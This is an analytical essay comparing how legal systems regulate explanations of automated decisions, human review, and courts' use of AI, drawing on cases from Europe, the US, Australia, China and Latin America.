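For loans, the evidence runs against legal origins theory, which suggested that common law countries would treat an explanation as a means of challenging a decision and that civil law countries would require one even if nobody complained. American lenders have had to offer reasons to every rejected applicant since the 1970s. In Europe, CK had to ask, complain and sue before anyone explained her score. The CJEU reasoned that she had a right to an explanation because nobody can contest a decision without understanding it, which is essentially why the House of Lords ruled for the prisoners in *Doody*.

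The prediction is more accurate for decisions by public authorities. French authorities must publish the rules of their algorithms and disclose that they use them, whether or not anyone objects, while Loomis and the Houston teachers had to go to court. But the French parliament created these duties in 2016, and American legislatures could pass similar ones. The laws in Colorado and California suggest that some are willing to.

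Transparency serves different people in China than in the other countries. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare the use of AI in Chinese courts with its use in American, British and Australian courts. They argue that transparency lets the parties contest what a system has done in the common law countries, but lets supervisors see what is happening below them in China. China's algorithm filings fit this description of transparency for supervisors, although they concern companies rather than courts.

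Lim and Akdemir left out European civil law countries because they expected those to share the common law countries' commitment to democracy and individual rights. CK's case supports that expectation, since the courts gave much the same justification for an Austrian customer's right to reasons as for an English prisoner's. The purpose of an explanation therefore seems to depend more on a country's political system than on its legal tradition.

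Enforcement fits a common law pattern better, but not consistently. A rejected American borrower can sue the lender, whereas CK began with a regulator. But Europeans can also sue under the GDPR, and in California only the state's privacy agency and attorney general will be able to enforce a business's duty to explain an automated decision.

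## When must a human being decide or review?

An explanation is of limited use unless someone can change the decision. Some laws therefore require a person to decide, while others let software decide and give the affected person a right to human review. Article 22 of the GDPR combines the two approaches for decisions based solely on automated processing. Where a national law authorises such a decision, however, the legislature chooses the safeguards, and Germany and Estonia have chosen different ones.

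### When a credit score is the decision

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could have an employee make the final click. The CJEU dealt with a related problem in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

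If the judges had accepted this argument, nobody would have owed OQ a proper explanation. SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a formula it had never seen. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The CJEU held that a score is an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it, which makes the agency responsible. The agency must therefore qualify for one of Article 22's three exceptions and provide the safeguards that go with it.

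Much still depends on how lenders use scores. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but rarely decisive on its own. Rejected applicants can hardly check whether this was true in their case, because only the lender knows how much weight it gave the score.

The CJEU also doubted whether Germany's existing provision on scoring, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, was a valid authorisation, and left the question to the German court. In February 2024 the German government proposed a replacement that would have permitted scoring but barred agencies from using addresses, social media activity or bank account transactions. The bill lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed and Germany held an early election.

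In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by several drivers whom Uber had blocked from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed each case, but the judges were not convinced that the review was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge. The court therefore treated the decisions as automated. So under the GDPR a company has to show that its reviewer could have reached a different result. That seems the right test, although the drivers had to go to an appeal court to get it applied.

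### Germany keeps discretion for officials

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, a public authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

Discretion means that the law lets an authority choose between several lawful outcomes. An authority that discovers an illegal building, for example, may order its demolition, demand changes or tolerate it. A family that meets the conditions for child benefit is entitled to it, so the official has no discretion. A margin of assessment is narrower and concerns judgements that courts will not fully re-examine, such as an examiner's view of a candidate's answer. A vague word in a statute does not by itself prevent automation.

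German tax offices may assess income tax by computer under their own statute, as long as nothing in the case calls for an official. A case calls for an official if, for example, the taxpayer has written something in a free-text field on the return. Taxpayers can therefore get a human to look at their case before the decision, without having to appeal.

The limits in section 35a are not constitutional, so parliament can depart from them in a later statute. But by default, a legislature or ministry must consider each kind of decision before an authority automates it. Estonia started from the opposite default.

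### Logging permits issued within seconds

In May 2021 Estonia's Environmental Board allowed logging on 8.5 hectares of forest near the village of Päraküla, including 4.4 hectares of clear-cutting. It registered ten forest notices, which in practice serve as permits. The land lay in the core of the "green network", a system of natural areas that planning law protects to preserve ecosystems. The Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board* describes the lawsuits that followed. A local association argued that the forest was home to 20 endangered bird species, and that the Board had given no reasons that would show whether it had considered them. An administrative court and an appeal court ruled against the association.

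In a case that Estonia's Supreme Court decided in September 2023, no official had considered the birds. Ivo Pilving, who chairs the court's administrative law chamber, explains in *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law* that the Board used an automated "expert system", which could issue a permit within seconds of receiving the application. The Board issued tens of thousands of permits a year.

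The municipality's plan did not set specific conditions for protecting this part of the green network, so the Board had the harder task of judging for itself what protection the area needed. The software was not programmed to make that judgement. The Supreme Court declared the permits unlawful because the Board had a duty to assess whether the logging would leave the network intact and working.

The Board had also failed to tell the public about the notices before it registered them. According to ERR News' *Estonia's top court*, the judges thought it would be enough to publish each notice in the information system and allow, for example, a week or ten days for objections. They ordered the Board to pay €19,000 towards the association's costs.

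The association lost on other points. It argued that the Board should have assessed the effect on the climate, but the judges said that felling one plot could not stop Estonia from meeting its climate targets, and that no guidelines existed for assessing the combined effect of felling many plots. They also refused to halt the registration of notices across the green network, because the law protecting it does not ban logging altogether, or even clear-cutting.

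The ruling left a good deal of room for automation. According to Pilving's summary, an algorithmic decision is an administrative act, subject to the same principles as any other. The authority must ensure that the data is correct and up to date and that the system follows the law. If the available technology cannot achieve this, a person has to take part. Standard decisions may be automated even if they involve discretion, but an official must decide complex or unusual cases.

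This is more flexible than section 35a, because it depends on whether the system can take account of everything the law makes relevant. But it works only if someone or something notices that a case is unusual, and the Board's software did not check for the feature that made these plots unusual.

Pilving's court has also heard a case in which software caused a problem before any decision was made. A man named Tammer tried to renew his weapons permit through a police website, but he could not get a psychiatrist's certificate in time, and the site would not accept an incomplete application. An official would have had to accept it and set a deadline for the missing document. The court excused his late application, though the majority did not find the website's design unlawful. According to a dissenting opinion, such portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them.

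### Estonia writes a general rule

When the Supreme Court decided the Päraküla case, Estonia had no general statute on automated decisions. Authorities had assumed that they could automate a decision if it had a legal basis and no statute forbade automation. An earlier bill had lapsed at the end of a parliamentary term. Around the end of 2025 the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs circulated a new draft that would generally permit authorities to automate decisions, even those involving discretion. The ministry gave the example of a surcharge for paying tax late, where software could weigh how late the payment was and how often the taxpayer had been late before.

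Two lawyers at the University of Tartu, Paloma Krõõt Tupay and Monika Mikiver, objected to the draft in the law faculty's opinion, *Arvamus eelnõule "Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus"* (2026). They argued that the constitution requires parliament itself to set limits on the use of public power, and that a blanket permission left those limits to each authority. They also doubted that one set of safeguards could be "suitable", as the GDPR requires, for every kind of decision, because the risks differ so much between, say, a welfare payment and the withdrawal of a licence.

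Their most important objection was to the ministry's reassurance that a person could always ask an official to check the result. Under such a system, they wrote, the machine makes the decisive choice, and a human becomes involved only if the affected person manages to challenge it. To do that, the person has to understand the grounds for the decision, which software often gives only in general terms. A mistake in a program also recurs in every similar case, while an official's mistake tends to affect only one.

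They also raised a practical problem with liability: Estonia's State Liability Act refers to damage caused by natural persons, which fits badly when no official acted. Pilving had earlier suggested an explicit provision treating an information system's actions as those of the public authority.

The government then narrowed the bill. The version that reached parliament allowed automation without a special statute only if the decision involved neither discretion nor "undefined legal concepts", meaning terms that an official has to interpret. Isamaa, a conservative party, wanted an outright ban on automating decisions that involved either.

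Minutes of a 2 June hearing by the constitutional committee of Estonia's parliament (Riigikogu, 2026) show why a ban worried the ministry. The ministry's representative, Illimar Pärnamägi, estimated that most administrative decisions involve discretion or terms that need interpretation, though he had no statistics. Pilving, speaking for the Supreme Court, warned that excessive restriction could slow innovation. He said that officials also follow guidelines rather than weighing each case from scratch. He thought it mattered more whether people could put their case than whether a person or a machine decided, and he recommended being moderately bold. The committee had also asked the data protection inspectorate, the University of Tartu and others for comments, but only the Supreme Court replied.

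Two days later the committee settled on a compromise, according to further minutes from the Riigikogu (2026). It dropped the restriction on undefined concepts, which the ministry expected to cause endless disputes over which concepts counted as undefined. It kept the restriction on discretion, so an authority may automate a discretionary decision only in the cases and by the procedure set out in a special statute. The committee rejected Isamaa's ban by six votes to one. The Riigikogu then passed the act, known as 866 SE, by 46 votes to 7 with two abstentions.

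| | Germany (section 35a) | Estonia (866 SE) |
|---|---|---|
| No discretion | Needs a legal provision that allows automation | The general act is enough |
| Discretion | Excluded, unless another statute departs from the rule | Needs a special statute |
| Terms that need interpretation | Allowed by legal provision, unless the authority has a margin of assessment | The general act is enough |

The two countries are closer than the Estonian draft suggested, though Estonia still leaves more to the authorities. Its new act is stricter than the Päraküla ruling in one respect, because the judges accepted automating standard discretionary decisions without requiring a special statute. Pärnamägi told the committee that the laws in each field would need to be checked one by one. The rules on logging permits in the green network may be among the first.

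Under the Estonian act, the parties to a case and applicants have a right to personal contact with an official and a right to be heard, and the authority must tell them about these rights. This protects applicants whom software has refused. It would have done little to protect the forest at Päraküla, because a landowner who gets a permit within seconds has no reason to ask for an official. The association needed to hear about the notice before the permit existed, so the Supreme Court's requirement of public notice would have helped it more than a right to personal contact.

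The Supreme Court obtained one addition to the bill, a digital seal on most automated decisions, which the government had removed as unnecessary. Pilving gave the example of a parent who applies for a nursery place and receives a message that looks like ordinary correspondence. The parent may not realise that it is a final decision and that the deadline for challenging it is approaching.

### Does a computer make decisions at all?

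Pilving's court treated the permits as administrative acts even though no official had thought about them. Australian judges reached a different conclusion in *Pintarich* (2018). Pintarich owed tax and a large interest charge. The tax office wrote to him that he could settle the debt by paying about A$839,000, including the interest, by a certain date. He borrowed money and paid, but the office then demanded the rest of the interest. An official had entered some details into a computer system, which generated the letter from a template, and had not checked the letter before it went out.

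The Full Federal Court ruled, by two to one, that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. The majority thought a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, and that the mental process was missing here. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the law could not go on ignoring how modern government makes decisions.

If a machine's output is not a decision, as the majority's view implies, it may be harder to challenge than an official's letter, because Australia's main statute on challenging government action covers "decisions". Australia's parliament has avoided this problem in some fields, such as social security, by providing that a computer's decision counts as the responsible official's. German legislators settled the same question in general terms with section 35a.

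From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without an official checking the accusation. The system spread the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter evenly over its weeks, so a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to be hiding earnings. It sent out questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The findings had undisputed legal effect, and the agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

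According to Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), a later review found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the system made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had some involvement. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. But even with human involvement, the agency accused thousands of innocent people.

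In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme made nearly the same arithmetical mistake with annual incomes and ended in a settlement, refunds and a royal commission. In both countries it took years for people to obtain redress through the courts.

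Legislatures in common law countries have also written general rules on human review. Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British companies and authorities may let software alone make significant decisions about people on nearly any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell the person about the decision, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request. The older, stricter rule now applies mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. Ireland, as an EU member, still applies the original Article 22.

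California has moved towards more human involvement. Since 2025 its law has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Under the state's new privacy rules on automated decisions, human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the system's output, examines it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The Amsterdam judges expected something similar of Uber.

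China relies on statutes as well. People there have the right to refuse a decision made solely by automated means, and the Administrative Penalties Law bars authorities from using records from electronic monitoring equipment, such as traffic cameras, as evidence until they have checked them.

Legal origins theory suggested that civil law countries would list the decisions that need a person, while common law countries would leave the matter to judges. Germany, *Pintarich* and the Michigan litigation fit this pattern. But Estonia proceeded as one would expect of a common law country. For years its authorities automated whatever no statute forbade, until judges set the limits in a dispute over ten forest notices. California's rule for health insurers, meanwhile, is the kind of list one would expect from a civil law country.

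### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Rules on human review assume that a person checking a machine's output will notice its errors. Several recent experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept such output too readily.

The study most relevant to European law took place in Italy and Germany. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals to make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers conclude that overseers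 need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

In the American study *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with and without help from a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI help or the system was unbiased. When the system favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The participants were not recruiters choosing real colleagues, which may have made them less careful.

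Experts trained to use AI can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in the use of AI, including its limits. All of them could consult a chatbot's advice on six written cases, but the researchers had planted errors in the advice that half of them received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against about 85% for the others. The trial was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients.

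The way an organisation sets up the review also affects how many errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. So an agency that makes its staff justify departing from a score, but not accepting it, may be discouraging the corrections it wants. In the same study, people who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it.

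The evidence on automation bias is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. That suggests some of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to advice. This does little to protect the person affected, since officials who defer to everybody will also defer to a faulty system.

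Adding a person can also make a good system worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. The combination tended to do better than both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A duty of human review is therefore easiest to defend for decisions where officials know something the system does not, such as the birds at Päraküla.

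Most of these experiments gave the reviewer little more than the case file and the machine's answer. But when a review begins with a complaint, the person affected can add what the system missed, for instance that the wages came from January. This is the best argument for the Estonian right to be heard and for the German free-text field. It does not answer the Tartu lawyers' point about people who never complain, whom Michigan's system treated as guilty.

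In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty systems look legitimate. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require this, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

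## Do courts themselves use AI differently?

Judges review decisions that software has made for other people, and many now use software in their own work. The most famous example, Estonia's "robot judge" for small claims, never existed. *Wired* reported in March 2019 that Estonia was designing one, and journalists and lawyers around the world repeated the story.

### Estonia has payment orders, not a robot judge

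In the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), a press adviser called the article about an AI judge misleading and denied that there had ever been such a project. The ministry did plan to automate more of the payment order, an existing procedure for undisputed debts.

In Estonia, a creditor owed up to €8,000 can apply for a payment order through the electronic court system. One department of Pärnu County Court handles the applications, at the Haapsalu courthouse according to the European e-Justice Portal. The system generates a proposal to pay and sends it to the debtor. If the debtor objects, the claim can continue as an ordinary lawsuit. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the department issues an order that a bailiff can enforce like a judgment. The software writes the documents and tracks the deadlines, while court officials handle tasks it can't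 do, such as tracing a debtor's address. In 2022 about half of Estonia's civil cases went through this department.

Little of this is AI in the modern sense, since the software follows fixed steps using data that the creditor supplies. But it does more than office work, because an automatically generated payment order is a final decision, as Kai Härmand (2023) explains in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements*. The procedure dates from 2006. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), part of an Oxford University survey, parties learn from the official description that their case is in a fast procedure, but it does not expressly mention that software produces the initial decision.

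Estonian courts use machine learning mainly for support. A program called Salme transcribes hearings with about 92% accuracy, and clerks correct the text. Another, Krat, removes personal data from judgments before publication. No Estonian statute or court rule specifically covers judges' use of AI, and judges do not have to disclose it. Under a plan for 2024 to 2030, AI would analyse evidence and help draft decisions in standardised cases, with the judge keeping final responsibility. In 2020, Chief Justice Villu Kõve went further, suggesting that AI might handle some standard matters from beginning to end, with people stepping in only for disputes or appeals. The payment order for undisputed debts already comes close to this.

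### Why Estonian judges stopped issuing payment orders for payday loans

The procedure is fair only if a debtor's silence means that the debt is genuine. Judges came to doubt this for consumer credit, and the courts agreed to temporarily stop processing such claims, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju County Court in Tallinn, told the broadcaster that a judge in an ordinary lawsuit compares the claim with the evidence but cannot do so in a payment-order case. Yet in a consumer credit case the court has to check that the lender acted responsibly. Lenders were giving loans to people who should not have received them, and the courts were "just creating more debtors".

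The duty to check comes largely from EU law. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the CJEU ruled that a court handling a payment order must be able to examine an unfair contract term even if the consumer has not objected. In 2020 it held that courts must also check, without being asked, whether a lender assessed the borrower's ability to repay. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026) has analysed this case law and the consequences of omitting the check. Software that fills in an order from the creditor's figures cannot make this check, because those figures do not show how the lender decided to lend.

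Külli Luha, an analyst at the ministry, reports that the courts received 31,120 payment-order applications in 2025, 34.3% fewer than in 2024. Luha gives no cause for this fall but attributes a similar fall in decided cases to consumer credit. The department decided 58% fewer consumer credit claims in 2025 than in 2023. The judges' refusal therefore probably explains most of the drop, although lenders may also have become more careful.

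Most of the missing claims were not filed as ordinary lawsuits instead. Luha's figures imply about 16,000 fewer payment-order applications than in 2024, but only about 2,300 more civil cases of all other kinds combined. Some lenders may have been waiting for the rules to change. A payment-order case takes 60 days on average, while a lawsuit that a judge decides on its merits takes 385.

The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, responded with plans to reform the procedure, create a register of people's existing loans, and use AI to screen loan applicants. That would move the automated check from the court to the lender. In 2026 the Riigikogu passed an act to speed up court proceedings. Its measures included simpler handling of easy cases, more specialised judges, and an average 50% rise in court fees for civil cases.

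Germany has issued payment orders by computer since the 1980s, and its courts do not examine whether the creditor's claim is justified either. But the German parliament, through the Code of Civil Procedure, excluded consumer loans whose annual interest rate is more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate, which keeps out many of the loans that worried the Estonian judges. In Estonia the judges had to exclude expensive loans themselves, much as they had to set the limits on automated logging permits. In France a judge looks at the creditor's documents before issuing an order.

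Common law courts also give creditors judgments that no judge has considered. An English creditor can sue online, and if the defendant does not reply, court staff can enter judgment for the full amount. American courts also decide most debt collection lawsuits by default. These judgments depend less on automation than on the assumption that a defendant who does not answer owes the money.

### What German and French judges may not delegate

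Article 92 of Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to judges, and Article 97 makes them independent and subject only to the law. German lawyers generally read these provisions as requiring a human to decide every case. The courts have therefore looked to AI for help with sorting and drafting.

The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart faced thousands of appeals from car owners over manipulated diesel emissions. Around 2022 it introduced OLGA, a program that IBM developed with the court. OLGA searches the judgment under appeal and the parties' documents for details such as the type of engine, and groups appeals that raise the same questions. Frankfurt's local court, whose district includes the country's largest airport, tested a similar program called Frauke on claims for late and cancelled flights. Frauke extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay, and suggests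 passages from the court's earlier judgments. Judges in both courts decide the outcome.

French law restricts courts more. Since 1978 the data protection act has barred them from using automated evaluations of aspects of someone's personality as the basis for a decision that involves judging that person's behaviour. A French judge could not base a sentence on a risk score like the one in Eric Loomis's case, though lawyers could argue about whether the ban covers a score that played only a minor part.

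In 2019 France banned the profiling of judges, after companies had begun to analyse the judgments that French courts publish online. It is an offence to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide, punishable by up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the ban, reasoning that such profiles could be used to put pressure on judges or to choose a favourable one.

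The French government has been cautious about its own projects too. In March 2020 it authorised DataJust, an algorithm that would learn from appeal court judgments how much compensation injured people receive. The Conseil d'État upheld the decree at the end of 2021, but the justice ministry abandoned the project a few weeks later. The Cour de cassation uses machine learning to remove personal data from judgments and to send new appeals to the right chamber. In April 2025 it published a report on further uses, such as finding appeals that raise the same question, and left decisions to judges.

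From December 2027 the EU's AI Act will reinforce this caution in all three member states. It classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, but not if it only does administrative tasks such as transcription. Outside supervision is otherwise limited, because the GDPR does not let data protection authorities supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. A party who suspects a judge relied on AI usually has to appeal.

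### Risk scores and chatbots in American courts

American judges use predictive software in decisions about liberty, the area in which French law is strictest. New Jersey has used the Public Safety Assessment in bail decisions since 2017. The tool calculates a score from nine factors, such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Its weights are public, unlike those of the tool in Loomis's case, and the judge may depart from its result.

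Judges often depart from risk scores. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. The economist Megan Stevenson found that the reform increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. This differs from the experiments in which reviewers followed biased advice. Experienced judges who make the same kind of decision every day may be harder to influence than people in a study, whether the advice is good or bad.

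Text-generating AI has caused courts more embarrassment. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors such as invented quotations. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. In both cases lawyers for the parties noticed the mistakes. In a Georgia divorce case mentioned in Lim and Akdemir's working paper, the trial judge relied on non-existent precedents and an appeal court reversed the decision.

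The US federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on AI in late July 2025. It allows judges and their staff to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions to it, including deciding cases, and tells them to verify its output. Each court can set its own policy, so the rules vary.

Other common law countries have chosen different limits. English guidance, first issued in December 2023, accepts AI for summarising text but warns judges against relying on it for legal research. A few months earlier, Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal said he had put ChatGPT's summary of an area of law he knew well into a judgment. In New South Wales, judges may not use generative AI to formulate their reasons or to assess evidence. Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI to make decisions without first consulting the public.

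Judges also have to decide whether to admit AI output as evidence. An American expert witness must show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party can try to avoid that test by presenting a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply the same test to such output, except when it comes from simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

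Lim and Akdemir point out that American courts have often admitted DNA evidence from secret software once the prosecution showed that the program was accurate overall. But in 2021 a New Jersey appeal court ordered that a murder defendant's experts be allowed to inspect the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program, under conditions that protected its trade secrets. The same reasoning would have helped Loomis.

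### Chinese judges and the systems that watch them

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on judicial AI that allow the technology to assist judges but not to decide in their place, however advanced it becomes. Judges may disregard its suggestions, and they remain responsible for their decisions. These written rules are close to the American guidance and the German constitution.

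Chinese judges work quite differently. Lim and Akdemir describe Faxin 2.0, a national platform launched in 2020 with the Supreme People's Court's backing. When a judge drafts a judgment in a claim for damages, for example, Faxin displays similar cases and the range of awards in them. If the draft award falls outside that range, the system warns the judge, records the warning under the judge's account and may refer the draft to a supervisor. It also logs each search and each suggestion the judge accepts or rejects. The parties see only the final judgment, so they cannot argue that the system chose the wrong cases for comparison.

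Career incentives add to the pressure. Chinese courts evaluate judges partly on how many cases they close, how often higher courts reverse them and how consistent they are with guidance from above. Lim and Akdemir argue that conforming to the system may therefore be a sensible career choice, whatever the judge thinks of its suggestion.

Faxin's algorithms find similar cases by looking for regular patterns in past decisions. In the Buick case, Judge Cardozo identified the reasoning behind earlier decisions. Faxin does not do this, so its similar cases are not precedents in the common law sense. The Chinese courts also do not publish every judgment and have removed some controversial ones, so the system learns from decisions that the authorities chose to keep public.

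Other AI systems handle particular kinds of case. Shanghai's "206" system checks the evidence in criminal cases against set standards and flags gaps, contradictions and breaches of procedure. That can protect a defendant from a careless prosecution, although the defence cannot question how the system works. Härmand describes Xiaozhi, an assistant for disputes over private loans and consumer credit. It lists the questions a judge should ask, assembles the evidence, reconstructs the history of the loan and can formulate a judgment. Härmand has the impression that judges have little room to change the questions. Estonian judges withdrew much the same kind of dispute from automated handling because nobody was examining the loans. Unlike a payment order, Xiaozhi does examine the loan, which is an advantage, but published accounts do not describe its training data.

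In 2024 the courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, introduced a system based on a large language model. The legal scholars John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li studied how judges there used it in writing their decisions. Lim and Akdemir see Shenzhen as evidence of central control rather than local freedom, because the city experiments within limits set by the Supreme People's Court and the Communist Party.

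It is unclear how much these systems change outcomes. Lim and Akdemir warn that they describe only the systems' design and official aims. Judges may appear to comply with the software while deciding as they would have anyway. Kentucky's judges did something similar openly.

### The same words in Chinese and common law courts

Courts in China and in the common law countries say that judicial AI should be reliable, unbiased, transparent and fair. Lim and Akdemir find that transparency serves different people in the two systems, and they find similar differences in what the two systems mean by the other three terms.

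| Word | Meaning in common law courts | Meaning in Chinese courts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The output is right in this case, and the other party can test it | Results are consistent across courts, because the state selects the data |
| Bias | Unequal treatment that violates a person's rights | A threat to social harmony and to trust in the party and the courts |
| Transparency | The parties can learn enough to contest the result | Supervisors can see each step the judge takes |
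| Fairness | A person can put their case to a judge whom they might persuade | Judges apply the law uniformly and follow standard steps |

The contrast is sharpest for human oversight, which both sides endorse. In the common law countries it means that a judge can overrule the software, so that its errors are caught. In China, according to Lim and Akdemir, it means that senior judges review colleagues who depart from the software's recommendation. That review can discourage judges from correcting errors. If Faxin's range of damages were too low, any judge who noticed and awarded more would have to explain the departure to a superior, while judges who missed the error would not have to explain anything.

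This is the paper's most useful finding, because China could comply in this way with a treaty that required "human oversight". The rest of the contrast is somewhat too neat. American courts fell short of the common law meaning of transparency when they accepted secret risk scores and DNA programs. Lim and Akdemir acknowledge this, and also that courts still use the tool from Loomis's case despite evidence of bias against Black defendants.

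A system can show judges similar cases without enforcing conformity. Since 2021 the United States Sentencing Commission has offered federal judges an online tool that gives the average and median sentences of defendants with similar offences and criminal records. It resembles Faxin's sentencing ranges, but it does not warn a superior when a judge imposes a different sentence. A federal judge must explain an unusual sentence in open court, and either side can appeal.

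Legal tradition does little to determine how countries regulate the analysis of individual judges' decisions. China and France are both civil law countries. Chinese courts analyse judges' decisions by name so that their superiors can compare them, while France makes it a crime for anyone to carry out such analysis. In the United States, companies have sold lawyers statistics on individual judges for more than a decade. These approaches reflect different ideas of judicial independence. French law shields judges from this scrutiny by the public and litigants, American law allows it, and Chinese practice exposes judges mainly to their superiors.

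Lim and Akdemir also ask why common law judges accept risk scores but react so strongly to invented precedents. They suggest that a score adds to a judge's power, whereas a machine that writes case law competes with judges' exclusive authority to say what the law is. Chinese judges act more as officials of the state and have less of that authority to lose. The idea is interesting but hard to test. A simpler explanation is that an invented case is plainly false, which a lawyer can discover in a minute. Nobody can prove that a defendant's risk score was wrong, because a score of 60% is consistent with the person reoffending or not.

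### Do judge-led courts adopt AI more readily?

Lim and Akdemir suggest that civil law courts may be more ready to use AI because their judges direct the proceedings. A judge who leads the inquiry has more tasks to give to AI and more control over how to use the results. They support this with examples from Latin America, but they limit the claim to "certain" civil law countries and assume that all else is equal.

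In Argentina's Río Negro province, a platform for tax debt cases validates documents, finds related proceedings and creates the digital files. The average time to resolve a case fell from 6.5 to 2.86 days, and the system had generated about 6,000 decisions by September 2023. In Brazil, the Supreme Court's VICTOR tool sorts appeals according to whether they raise a question important enough for the court to hear. ASSIS, a tool at the state court of Rio de Janeiro built on GPT-4, analyses earlier decisions to draft judgments in the individual judge's style.

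These courts have gone further than most. But France and Germany also have judge-led procedure, and they have been at least as cautious as England. Lim and Akdemir's claim rests on Latin America and China. The premise is also weaker for private disputes, where a German or French judge organises the proceedings and questions the parties, but the parties mostly decide which facts and evidence to put forward. The contrast with common law is much stronger in criminal cases, but there the evidence goes against the claim. American judges use risk scores when they set bail or pass sentence, and English probation officers use them in reports to judges, while French law has restricted them since 1978. Civil law does not explain the French rule, since prisons in Catalonia, in civil law Spain, have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions on prisoners' release.

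The number of similar cases explains the pattern better. Brazil's courts have around 80 million cases pending. Río Negro's platform handles tax debts, Estonia's handles undisputed private debts, and the German programs handle diesel cars and late flights. In each field, one side is often the same company or public body, the facts fit on a form, and the court would otherwise write nearly the same judgment thousands of times. Common law courts also use AI where they face the same problem. Singapore's courts offer AI translations and summaries to people without lawyers in small claims cases, and India's Supreme Court has used AI since 2019 to translate judgments into Indian languages.

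Common law judges have set firm limits as well. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, prohibited lower-court judges from using AI to reach findings or decide cases. In Brazil, a civil law country, a National Council of Justice resolution of March 2025 requires human supervision of judicial AI. In both cases, a central body imposed the rules on other courts in advance.

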